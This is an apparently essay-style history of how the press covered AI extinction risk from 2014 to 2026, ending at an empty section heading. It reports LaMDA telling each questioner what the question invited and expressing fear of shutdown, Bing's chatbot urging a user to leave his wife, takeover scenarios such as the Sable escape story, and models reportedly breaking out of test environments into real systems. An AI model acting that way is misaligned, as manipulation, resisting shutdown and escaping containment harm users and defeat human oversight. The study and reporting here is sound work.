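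Each of these stories began with a remark by somebody whose remarks were already news, rather than with a reporter investigating AI, so they took little work to produce and were easy to put on a front page. The remarks were poor evidence about the danger, because Hawking was a cosmologist and Gates and Musk ran or had run companies in other fields. (Musk later helped to found OpenAI.) But they gave editors a short quotation from a household name, which Bostrom could not provide.

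They also brought others into the news. Galef (2014), in *November 2014 Newsletter*, written for the Future of Life Institute, pointed to articles on AI risk in the Financial Times, Computerworld and The New York Times, which had turned down the op-ed that spring. Not all of this coverage came from the hard-news desks; Nick Bilton's November column in the Times on AI as a threat appeared in the Style section.

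*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's long profile of Bostrom from November 2015, said that the debate about superintelligence had taken place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals. As a result, both sides had appeared "in caricature", with headlines announcing either doom or a reprieve from it.

### The open letter of January 2015

In response to the demon headlines, Tegmark banned journalists from a conference he was planning in Puerto Rico, where leading AI researchers would discuss safety. He wanted the researchers to find common ground, and he thought the media had an incentive to show them quarrelling. He also forbade participants to reveal who had said what, and gave the meeting the least alarming title he could devise, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges".

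About seventy people, including Musk, Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, met for three days from 2 January. When asked by what year human-level AI would have at least an even chance of existing, the researchers there gave a median answer of 2055, though a few guessed it would take centuries. The meeting produced an open letter urging researchers to aim for AI that is beneficial as well as capable, which more than eight thousand people eventually signed. A companion document listed research topics, from privacy and law to the control of superintelligence.

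CNET presented the open letter as experts acting to protect mankind from machines, and BBC News presented it as a promise to rein in AI research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was a furious response to such coverage. It called the letter "pretty bloodless" and noted that neither outlet had quoted anyone who helped write it. Both had instead used old remarks by Musk and Hawking. Popular Science accused many journalists of lying to their readers, and at least its charge of laziness was well founded.

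The magazine then phoned people for comment, which it had accused the others of not doing. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel and contributed to the letter, told it that the popular press always went for the "really extreme angle of superintelligence". He thought that was one thing to worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that coverage had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

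Selman also made Lanier's point about faster hardware more precisely. If each additional yes-or-no choice in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. This argument is less relevant to whether machines can overtake people, who face the same exponential growth and manage with approximate answers.

Musk then announced a $10 million donation, through the Future of Life Institute, for research on keeping AI beneficial, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science had to add an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Tegmark's book shows that Musk had pledged the money at the conference on 4 January, before the letter came out. No reporters were in the room, and a rule barred participants from repeating what people said, so outsiders had little chance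 of knowing how seriously the organisers took the danger. CNET and the BBC exaggerated the letter, but they were closer than Popular Science to what some of the people behind it feared.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known objection of the period came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said that "fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He meant that killer robots might one day be a problem, but the prospect was still remote and people had more urgent things to do. Ng also told Tegmark that the worry was a distraction that could do harm by slowing progress in AI.

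Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that companies were spending billions expressly to build human-level AI, so a better analogy was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Tegmark compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will probably burn down. He thought the real disagreement was about when human-level AI would arrive. Ng expected it to take much longer and so naturally put other problems first. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100 per cent sure that it would not happen in his lifetime.

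Jaron Lanier also returned to the subject in "The Myth of AI", a conversation on Edge, where Russell answered with an argument about ordinary optimisation. If a system controls *n* variables but the goal its designers wrote down depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values when that helps even slightly with the goal. For a self-driving car told only to minimise journey time, those other variables include the passenger's comfort and the safety of pedestrians. This can happen without malice or consciousness, and engineers can observe it in quite simple software.

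In 2017 Zachary Lipton, then finishing a doctorate in machine learning in San Diego, criticized press coverage of AI in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, the first essay of a planned series on his blog, Approximately Correct. He argued that demand for AI stories had outgrown the supply of people able to write them. From his own blogging he estimated that articles on deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent advances, drew about ten times as many readers as other data science stories, and he said this attracted opportunists. He called a Vanity Fair article on Musk and Hassabis a "masterclass" in low-quality journalism, and objected that futurists were presented alongside sober researchers without any warning to readers.

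Lipton argued convincingly that this might persist because anyone who understood machine learning well enough to report on it could earn far more by practising it. The first journalist he named as covering AI well, Jack Clark, had already left Bloomberg for OpenAI.

One of Lipton's readers argued that mainstream reporters were quite consistent in separating narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, and that the public needed no other distinction. Lipton replied that bad coverage far outweighed good. Neither had counted articles, though other researchers later did. Another reader objected that critics kept blending different versions of the singularity and then mocking the silliest. This was partly fair, because Lipton called the singularity "quasi-religious" and tied it only to Kurzweil.

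More fundamentally, Lipton worried that stories about sentient machines would blind people to problems that already existed, such as biased decisions by algorithms, lost jobs, and recommendation systems that optimise only for clicks. Current Affairs later made the same case at length, and added that two pioneers of deep learning, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had considered superintelligence a minimal concern, though Bengio changed his mind in 2023. Lipton's argument is about what newspapers should cover, so it could be right even if the long-term danger is real. But his last example fits this argument poorly, because a system that maximises clicks at the expense of its users is a small case of what Russell had described.

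### Scott Alexander's parody

Believers had their own complaints about journalists. In 2014, Scott Alexander published *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. It is a set of invented news items that treat familiar disasters the way he thought reporters treated AI. Alexander, a psychiatrist writing under a pen name, later fell out with The New York Times over its plan to print his full name.

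In one of them, scientists warn that runaway global warming could begin if carbon dioxide reaches 500 parts per million. "More conservative scientists" then tell the public not to worry, because levels are not that high yet. He is mocking the habit of answering a warning about the future with a fact about the present. Reporters did this whenever they followed Bostrom's argument with an expert who said that today's programs could barely recognise a cat. The expert was right, but this refuted only the claim that the danger was immediate.

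In another item, tacticians worry that Russia might invade Ukraine, for example by dropping the 5th Battalion by parachute at night. Experts point out that the 5th Battalion cannot make night drops, so the reporter concludes that Russia will not invade, mistaking an illustration for the argument. Writers on AI risk are easily misread this way because readers demand an example of how a superior mind would win, though nobody can say exactly how it would. Even if a machine could not turn people into paperclips, it might do harm in other ways.

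He also imagined an informative and rigorous article on climate change that opened with a picture of the Statue of Liberty buried in ice, taken from the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. He was criticizing editors who illustrate careful articles with film stills, because anyone who only glances at the page gets their impression of the subject from the film.

The parody works because nearly everyone accepts that climate change and invasions are real dangers. Critics among Alexander's readers saw that it was weak for the same reason. One asked what had happened to the idea that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and noted that neither the United Nations nor the American government seemed concerned. A more sympathetic reader did not blame the press, because most computer scientists who studied AI were not talking about extinction and reporters had written down what they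 found. The parody can show that certain replies to a warning are bad, but the warning may still be mistaken.

At the top of the post, Alexander conceded that the media had "actually done a much better job than I expected" and deserved some credit, though people usually quote only the jokes.

Meanwhile, his commenters were arguing about a real Vox article that gave five reasons not to worry about AI. One was that nobody can simulate a brain, because nobody can even predict the weather for long. A reader replied that prediction and simulation are different tasks. The reader argued that a model that produces believable weather is much easier to build than one that correctly predicts next month's weather, and that a machine needs to think well, not to reproduce a particular person's thoughts.

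### Terminator pictures

The newspapers' favourite film was *The Terminator* (1984). In it and its sequels, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity with armed robots. Tegmark lost count of the articles illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. As an example, he gave the Daily Mail headline "Stephen Hawking Warns That Rise of Robots May Be Disastrous for Mankind". He joked that such articles were impressive because they summed up so briefly the scenario his colleagues did not worry about.

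He found up to three mistakes in them: that the machine must be conscious, that it must be evil, and that it must be a robot. He compared the danger to an engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric dam and drowns an anthill. The engineer does not hate ants and need not be near them. A superintelligence could likewise do its damage through an internet connection, by making money and paying people to act for it. The pictures mislead readers about how to judge the threat. Someone who expects a metal soldier will feel reassured by seeing a real robot fall over on a staircase.

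In *Life, but not as we know it*, the media scholar Goode (2018) observed that sensational news stories used Skynet as shorthand for the threat of AI, while sober ones used it to ridicule anybody who took the threat seriously. He was still reluctant to do away with such stories. He argued that the public needs "evocative stories" to enter the debate at all, because AI is highly technical and its future is even more abstract.

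The people who worried about AI had been using films too. Hawking and colleagues opened with one, and Wei put Skynet in the headline of an article agreeing with them. In *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Tegmark compared AI with nuclear weapons, which people had learned to fear partly from the television film *The Day After*. He hoped for a future horror film about AI "less unrealistic than Terminator III". Even careful outlets used the old imagery. Scientific American titled an interview *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, though in it he worried about a company growing rich and powerful through superhuman AI.

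### Standing without urgency

By 2017 reviewers and editors were taking the idea more seriously. Rose noted in *When Machines Run Amok*, a review of *Life 3.0* for The Wall Street Journal, that the idea was more widely believed than a few years before, partly thanks to Tegmark. Haggstrom (2018), a Swedish mathematician who had written about the same risks, recommended a news article on existential risk in the journal Science, in which Tegmark repeated Bostrom's earlier point about trial and error.

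Vox published one of the fullest explanations of AI risk for general readers in December 2018, four years after it had listed five reasons not to worry. Kelsey Piper wrote it for Future Perfect, a section of the site inspired by effective altruism, a movement to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" worked through nine questions a doubtful reader might ask, including why people could not just switch the machine off and whether climate change was more likely to kill people. Piper mentioned Hawking and Musk at the start, then moved quickly to researchers and their arguments. Other coverage usually focused on a celebrity's remark and treated the argument as background, if it included the argument at all.

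Politicians remained wary of raising the subject. Hillary Clinton wrote in her memoir of the 2016 campaign that every visit to Silicon Valley left her more alarmed about AI, and that her staff "lived in fear" that she would bring up the rise of the robots at a town hall in Iowa. According to Current Affairs, which quotes the passage, she later wondered whether she should have. Her advisers apparently expected voters to find her concern ridiculous, and because she kept it private, political reporters could not cover it.

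### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The biggest AI story of 2022 before ChatGPT was about sentience rather than superintelligence. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had been testing whether LaMDA, a system for building chatbots, would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient, or able to feel. On 11 June The Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's account of his claim, and the story spread around the world within days. Lemoine also posted an edited transcript in which LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. Google had put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and said its own reviewers had found no evidence for his view.

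Tiku's article was better than many that followed it. When she asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine told her she got that answer because she had treated it like a robot. If so, the system was giving each questioner the kind of answer the question invited, and its talk of fear in Lemoine's transcript was no better as evidence than its denial to Tiku. Most experts who commented made a similar point. LaMDA had learned to continue a conversation plausibly from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes a great deal about fear and death.

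Sentience is a separate question from superintelligence. LaMDA was much less capable than a person at most things, whether or not it felt anything, and a machine could be more intelligent than everyone alive without feeling anything. Yet headlines about an AI that had "come to life" drew on the same films as the warnings about Skynet, and readers could easily have confused the two. Readers who then saw the experts dismiss Lemoine's claims might well have concluded that they had dismissed Bostrom's too.

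Google fired Lemoine in July. Few people outside the company had been able to check his claim, because the version of LaMDA he had used was not publicly available. Four months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public question a chatbot directly.

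## Why did warnings of extinction reach the front pages in 2023, and what followed in 2024 and 2025?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who signed up. By January about 100 million people a month were using it, according to an estimate from the bank UBS, reported by Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). ChatGPT probably did not set the record, since Korzekwa (2023) found in *How popular is ChatGPT?* that the game Pokémon GO had grown faster, though he still thought ChatGPT's growth was exceptional.

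Most of that winter's stories were about practical matters, such as pupils cheating on essays and the threat to Google's search business. A stranger story came in February, when Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Early in the year, Time's cover story *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (2023) told readers to be at least as concerned as excited, but it was mainly about competition between companies.

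### The pause letter and a laugh at the White House

On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It raised worries ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", though it did not use the word "extinction".

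Musk signed the letter, as he had signed one in 2015. So did Yoshua Bengio, who had once thought superintelligence a minimal concern. Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. Unlike Hawking's 2014 article, the letter also contained a request that a politician could accept or refuse.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published on Time's website on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armies. He wanted governments to track every specialised chip sold and to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. His reason was Bostrom's old point that humanity cannot rely on trial and error when the first mistake could be fatal.

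Sympathisers argued over whether the article would alienate readers. One of them sent it to four friends who had nothing to do with AI. The first couldn't see why a machine would want to kill everyone but favoured caution because experts took the idea seriously. The second also wanted safeguards but thought the article was overwrought.

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents with the president's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. According to the transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted, and got a routine answer about a policy blueprint from the previous October. He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. "It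 sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked, and she said again that there was a comprehensive process. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

Doocy's deadpan delivery encouraged the laughter, so the transcript is imperfect evidence of what people in the room thought of the idea. But the coverage focused on the laughter. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a "robot apocalypse". The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) was more serious but confused the two documents, describing Jean-Pierre as responding to a letter from Yudkowsky's institute.

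### Hinton and the twenty-two words

Geoffrey Hinton was much harder to ridicule, because he had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and, in 2012, he and two students had built the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks. The New York Times (2023) reported on 1 May that he had left Google, after more than a decade there, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that part of him now regretted his life's work.

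He had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away, or more. He changed his mind in 2022, when he watched Google and OpenAI build systems from far larger amounts of text and came to suspect that what happened inside them was in some ways better than what happens in a brain. His immediate fears were of fake pictures and lost jobs. He saw the threat to humanity as less immediate, but worried that models pick up unexpected behaviour from their data while companies were starting to let them run the code they write. Like Kurzweil, he extrapolated from past progress, though without charting it, telling people to take the difference between AI five years earlier and AI now and "propagate it forwards". The paper noted that many of his students and colleagues called the threat hypothetical.

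Politicians took up the subject that month. Heads of AI companies met President Biden, and on 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Sunak's office listed "existential threats" among the topics they discussed.

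All three executives then signed the statement that finally put extinction on the front pages. It appeared on 30 May and was a single sentence of 22 words, which held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the other signatories and records that no leader at Meta signed. The centre, a non-profit in San Francisco, confirmed each name by email or in person. (The pause letter had briefly carried false ones.)

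Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such fears only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which also noted how difficult it could be to raise the most severe risks. Hendrycks kept the statement short on purpose, because a list of thirty proposals would have divided people who agreed about the danger, as the proposed pause had. As a result, the statement did not explain how extinction might come about, and Roose observed that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining it.

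The Times, the Daily Mail and the i led with the warning the next morning, three of the dozen British papers covered in Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023). Four others led with Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages, and the Daily Star with a Russian "espionage whale". According to BBC News' *Newspaper headlines*, The Times also reported that some experts thought the existential threat a distraction from nearer dangers. In America, National Public Radio's account, carried by Michigan Public (2023), still treated the document with some humour, calling it a "we're-on-the-brink-of-crisis statement".

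Time's next contribution was the cover of its 12 June issue, which read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I glowing, above the question "How Real is the Risk?" In 2011 the magazine had promised immortality on its cover. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* collected angry replies from Twitter, including one that recalled Time's cover about the millennium bug, though a few tweets are weak evidence of what readers in general thought.

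Hendrycks's essay in that issue of Time, *Survival of the Fittest* (2023), made a calmer argument than the cover implied. It argues that firms that hand decisions to AI outcompete firms that keep people in charge, so each firm hands over a little more until even the chief executive's job is nominal. Countries face the same pressure, and people lose control without any machine attacking them. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden intelligence explosion, so much of the old case against the singularity doesn't apply to it.

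### Speakers, evidence or a product?

Of the four signs of acceptance, the choice of speakers changed first, in late March, when Bengio signed the same open letter as Musk. Officials had to respond within two days and began to respond seriously in May. The tone of coverage changed after Hinton's interview. Warnings of extinction became lead stories last, at the end of May, although ChatGPT had already moved coverage of AI in general out of the features pages. These changes took nine weeks and reinforced one another. Editors had more reason to lead with the 30 May statement because Hinton had been in the news all month and Altman had just appeared before the Senate.

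New evidence played a smaller part in the 2023 coverage than one might expect. GPT-4 was strong evidence that machines were becoming capable faster than most researchers had predicted, but not that people would lose control of them, and nobody had produced a new argument on that point. The pause letter's references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, all at least three years old. The evidence affected coverage mainly because people like Hinton, who understood it, changed their minds and spoke to the press.

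That leaves the speakers and ChatGPT, whose effects can be roughly compared using earlier events. In 2014 and 2015 the press had famous speakers but no product for readers to try, and the headlines soon passed. From December 2022 to February 2023 it had ChatGPT but few prominent people warning of extinction, and its coverage focused on homework. It first had both in the spring of 2023. Three episodes cannot prove a cause, but they suggest that the new speakers put extinction on the front page and that ChatGPT convinced editors their readers would care. The speakers were also better qualified than before, since the people who signed the May statement had built the systems, while Hawking was a cosmologist.

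### "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday"

The pause letter cited in its support a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues. Three days later, the four rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) and said they were dismayed by its "positive media coverage". They listed harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build these systems, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, pointed out in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT4".

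Their claim that the letter addressed none of the present harms was too strong. The letter opened with concerns about propaganda and jobs, and they agreed with its call for watermarks on synthetic media. They argued more persuasively that talk of "digital minds" makes the machine sound responsible, when a company chose to build and sell it. They also asked why artists, gig workers and migrants at "digital border walls" had no say in a debate about technology that already affected them.

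Hinton got the same answer. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), writing from Oxford in *No need to wait for the future*, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and pointed to biased decisions, unreliable answers and the water and power that data centres consume. After the 30 May statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres at once. If they didn't, the matter was less urgent than the war in Ukraine or climate change, which the statement left out. Yudkowsky did believe it, and concluded that the data centres should be shut. Most signatories could answer that the danger was some years away and that the remedies would also take years, but the 22-word statement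 was too short to explain this.

In June the objection reached the journal Nature. Its editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that describing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that when executives write the warnings, they determine who counts as an expert. Neither argument bears on whether the danger is real. A week later, the Washington Post published an article on how students at elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse", in which critics said the fear was closer to religion than to research. Horgan and Zorpette had made the same complaint about Kurzweil, but the students, unlike him, expected no reward.

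The fullest reply came from Price and Connelly (2023), a philosopher and a historian who had each directed Cambridge's centre for studying existential risk. In *Nature and the Machines*, they argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the figure near one in 100. Under pressure from NASA, managers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals that failed, overruled their engineers' advice to delay the launch. Price and Connelly took commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. They wrote that *Nature* could not possibly have the expertise to show that the risk from AI fell below that limit.

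This argument answers the editorial's word "fearmongering" well but is less useful as a guide for editors, since a very low threshold would also admit many other imagined disasters, and the authors have to rely on the scientists' standing to exclude those. They also called it absurd to suppose that people can't worry about two things at once, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, made the same plea in Time that August. People can worry about both, but a newspaper has only one lead story a day, so the two compete for space. A later experiment found little sign that this competition makes readers care less about present harms.

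Some journalists asked what their duty was in covering the warnings. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reported the suspicion that company leaders were playing up the threat to seem powerful and responsible, but reasoned that reporters might have to get used to covering AI as an existential threat if experts were debating it as one. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which specializes in such threats, told the Review that the warnings would be useful if they got governments to start managing AI, and that scientists still differed on whether superintelligent machines would ever exist.

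By the following spring, the objections had become standard. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argued that catastrophe "sells too well" and makes misinformation and lost creative work seem trivial. In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, the economist Amar Bhidé called the alarm a mania and expected AI to develop as gradually as telephones and vaccines had. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* described the debate as a battle between factions, some worried about the far future, some about today's chatbots and some about revenue.

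### A boardroom and a bill

In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit of 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes. The delegates, including China's, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Two weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors gave little explanation, and reporters turned to a familiar story of cautious "doomers" against people who wanted to build faster. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, whose most famous donor, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, had been convicted of fraud that same month. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board of a discovery that might threaten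 humanity. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that worries about product safety had not caused it.

The early story still did lasting damage by making concern about extinction look like the belief of an incompetent faction. It also gave business reporters a subject they knew how to investigate. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Kelsey Piper then revealed in Vox that departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Readers could follow these stories and be angry about them without having any opinion on the intelligence explosion.

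California's Senate Bill 1047 also brought the subject into political coverage. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic abilities and keep the means to shut them down. They could have been taken to court if they neglected these duties and a model caused mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

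The bill tested whether those who signed the statement of May 2023 had meant it. Altman had signed it and had told senators he wanted regulation, but his company now argued that any rules should be federal. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. The press covered the bill seriously throughout, but wrote mostly about the lobbying. It asked much more often whether the bill would drive companies out of California than whether the disasters it described could happen.

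At the end of that year Transformer's *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously*, an essay for an annual set of predictions about journalism, said that most journalists met the idea of AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and took it for a marketing stunt. It compared this with the slow response to the climate scientist James Hansen's warning to the Senate in 1988. Critics of the extinction warnings had been saying for eighteen months that the subject dominated the news. Both sides were relying on impressions, and they were partly talking about different things. Extinction had been very prominent for one spring, but few reporters had ever treated superintelligence as something that might arrive soon.

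### 2025: a scenario and a blog post

Officials had also grown less sympathetic to the warnings. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Three months later he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*.

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month story of the near future by a small forecasting group led by a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander helped write it. In the story, a fictional company automates its programming, then its research, and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. The reader then picks one of two endings. In the first, the company races a Chinese rival, and the company's machines eventually kill everyone. In the second, it slows down, and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

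Kevin Roose covered "AI 2027" in The New York Times on the day it came out and quoted the head of a leading research institute, who saw no scientific evidence behind it. In The New Yorker, Joshua Rothman compared it with an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who called AI a "normal technology" that institutions would take decades to absorb. The Financial Times had raised much the same objection to Kurzweil in its review of his book.

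The most useful criticism came from a physicist who blogs as titotal and checked the equations. One of the curves behind the forecast was based on the assumption that each doubling of AI's abilities takes a tenth less time than the one before. As in Good's intelligence explosion, such doublings add up to a finite time. If the first takes five months, ability becomes infinite after fifty months, almost regardless of its starting level, so the explosion the curve appears to predict is already built into it. The forecasters conceded some of his points and later moved their dates back. Newspapers had mostly reported the story without examining the equations, understandably, because a story with dates is far easier to summarise.

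Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", posted on his blog on 10 June, had the opposite mood. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, and so far it was less weird than one might expect. He forecast systems with original insights in 2026 and robots doing real tasks in 2027. The head of the best-known AI company had announced, in the vocabulary of Vinge and Good, that the singularity had begun. Technology sites reported the forecasts, but The Verge took its headline from an aside that an average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. That was a reasonable choice, because nobody could check whether the takeoff had started, and Mittelstadt and Wachter had complained in 2023 that companies kept figures like the one for water to themselves. Altman did not, however, show how he had arrived at it.

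### The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the output is good, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and that nobody can read the system's aims off the numbers. Training rewards what a system does, which may leave it with different aims from the ones intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, but people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence with such accidental aims would have no reason to keep people alive and would be able to stop them interfering. They illustrate the danger with a long story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers, and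 they want a treaty to halt work on superintelligence everywhere.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a best-seller, and its reviews varied widely. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari went through the argument step by step and found it clear, though its conclusions were hard to accept. Publishers Weekly, which reviews books for booksellers, thought it a frightening warning that should be taken seriously.

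Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a Scientology manual and its authors to tiresome students on drugs. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in physics, was as hostile in The Atlantic but gave more reasons. He thought the book relied on a loose idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, and that its authors were serving the industry they opposed by spreading a fantasy of all-powerful machines. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the book readable, even compelling, but judged its argument fatally flawed and advised readers to worry about problems such as climate change instead.

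Becker's first objection matters most to the argument. If abilities in science, persuasion and engineering do not rise together, or soon reach limits, a machine might be dangerous without being unstoppable. The book's weak point is its certainty. An analogy with evolution can show that training may produce unintended aims, but "everyone dies" requires those aims to be lethal nearly every time, and several reviewers who took the risk seriously did not accept that step. Marche's comparison describes how the book feels but does not address whether it is right. Readers mistook the Sable story for the argument it illustrated, a problem Alexander had parodied in 2014. Alexander also reviewed the book, and although he shared the fears expressed in it, he found the story unconvincing.

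The same newspaper could publish articles that took several attitudes. Four days before publication, The New York Times had run a long and fairly respectful profile of Yudkowsky by Roose.

### A duke, a strategist and a ban

On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Unlike the 2023 letter calling for a pause, it names superintelligence and does not specify a number of months. It has drawn 134,015 signatures, against 31,810 for the earlier letter, though signing a web page takes little effort.

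Hinton and Bengio signed again, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, did not. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Guardian's headline began with "Harry and Meghan". Dean Ball, who had recently advised the White House on AI, objected that the demand was too vague to turn into policy. The statement does not specify who would enforce a ban or how anyone would recognise a superintelligence before building it.

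## What did the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 show?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By Thursday the post had passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). X counts how often people see a post, so the number of readers was smaller. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, over much the same worry, drew only 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

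Events that summer had prepared people for the story. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders, had asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Many voters also disliked the industry because they worried about electricity bills and jobs, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that these worries had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections.

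### Tuesday to Sunday

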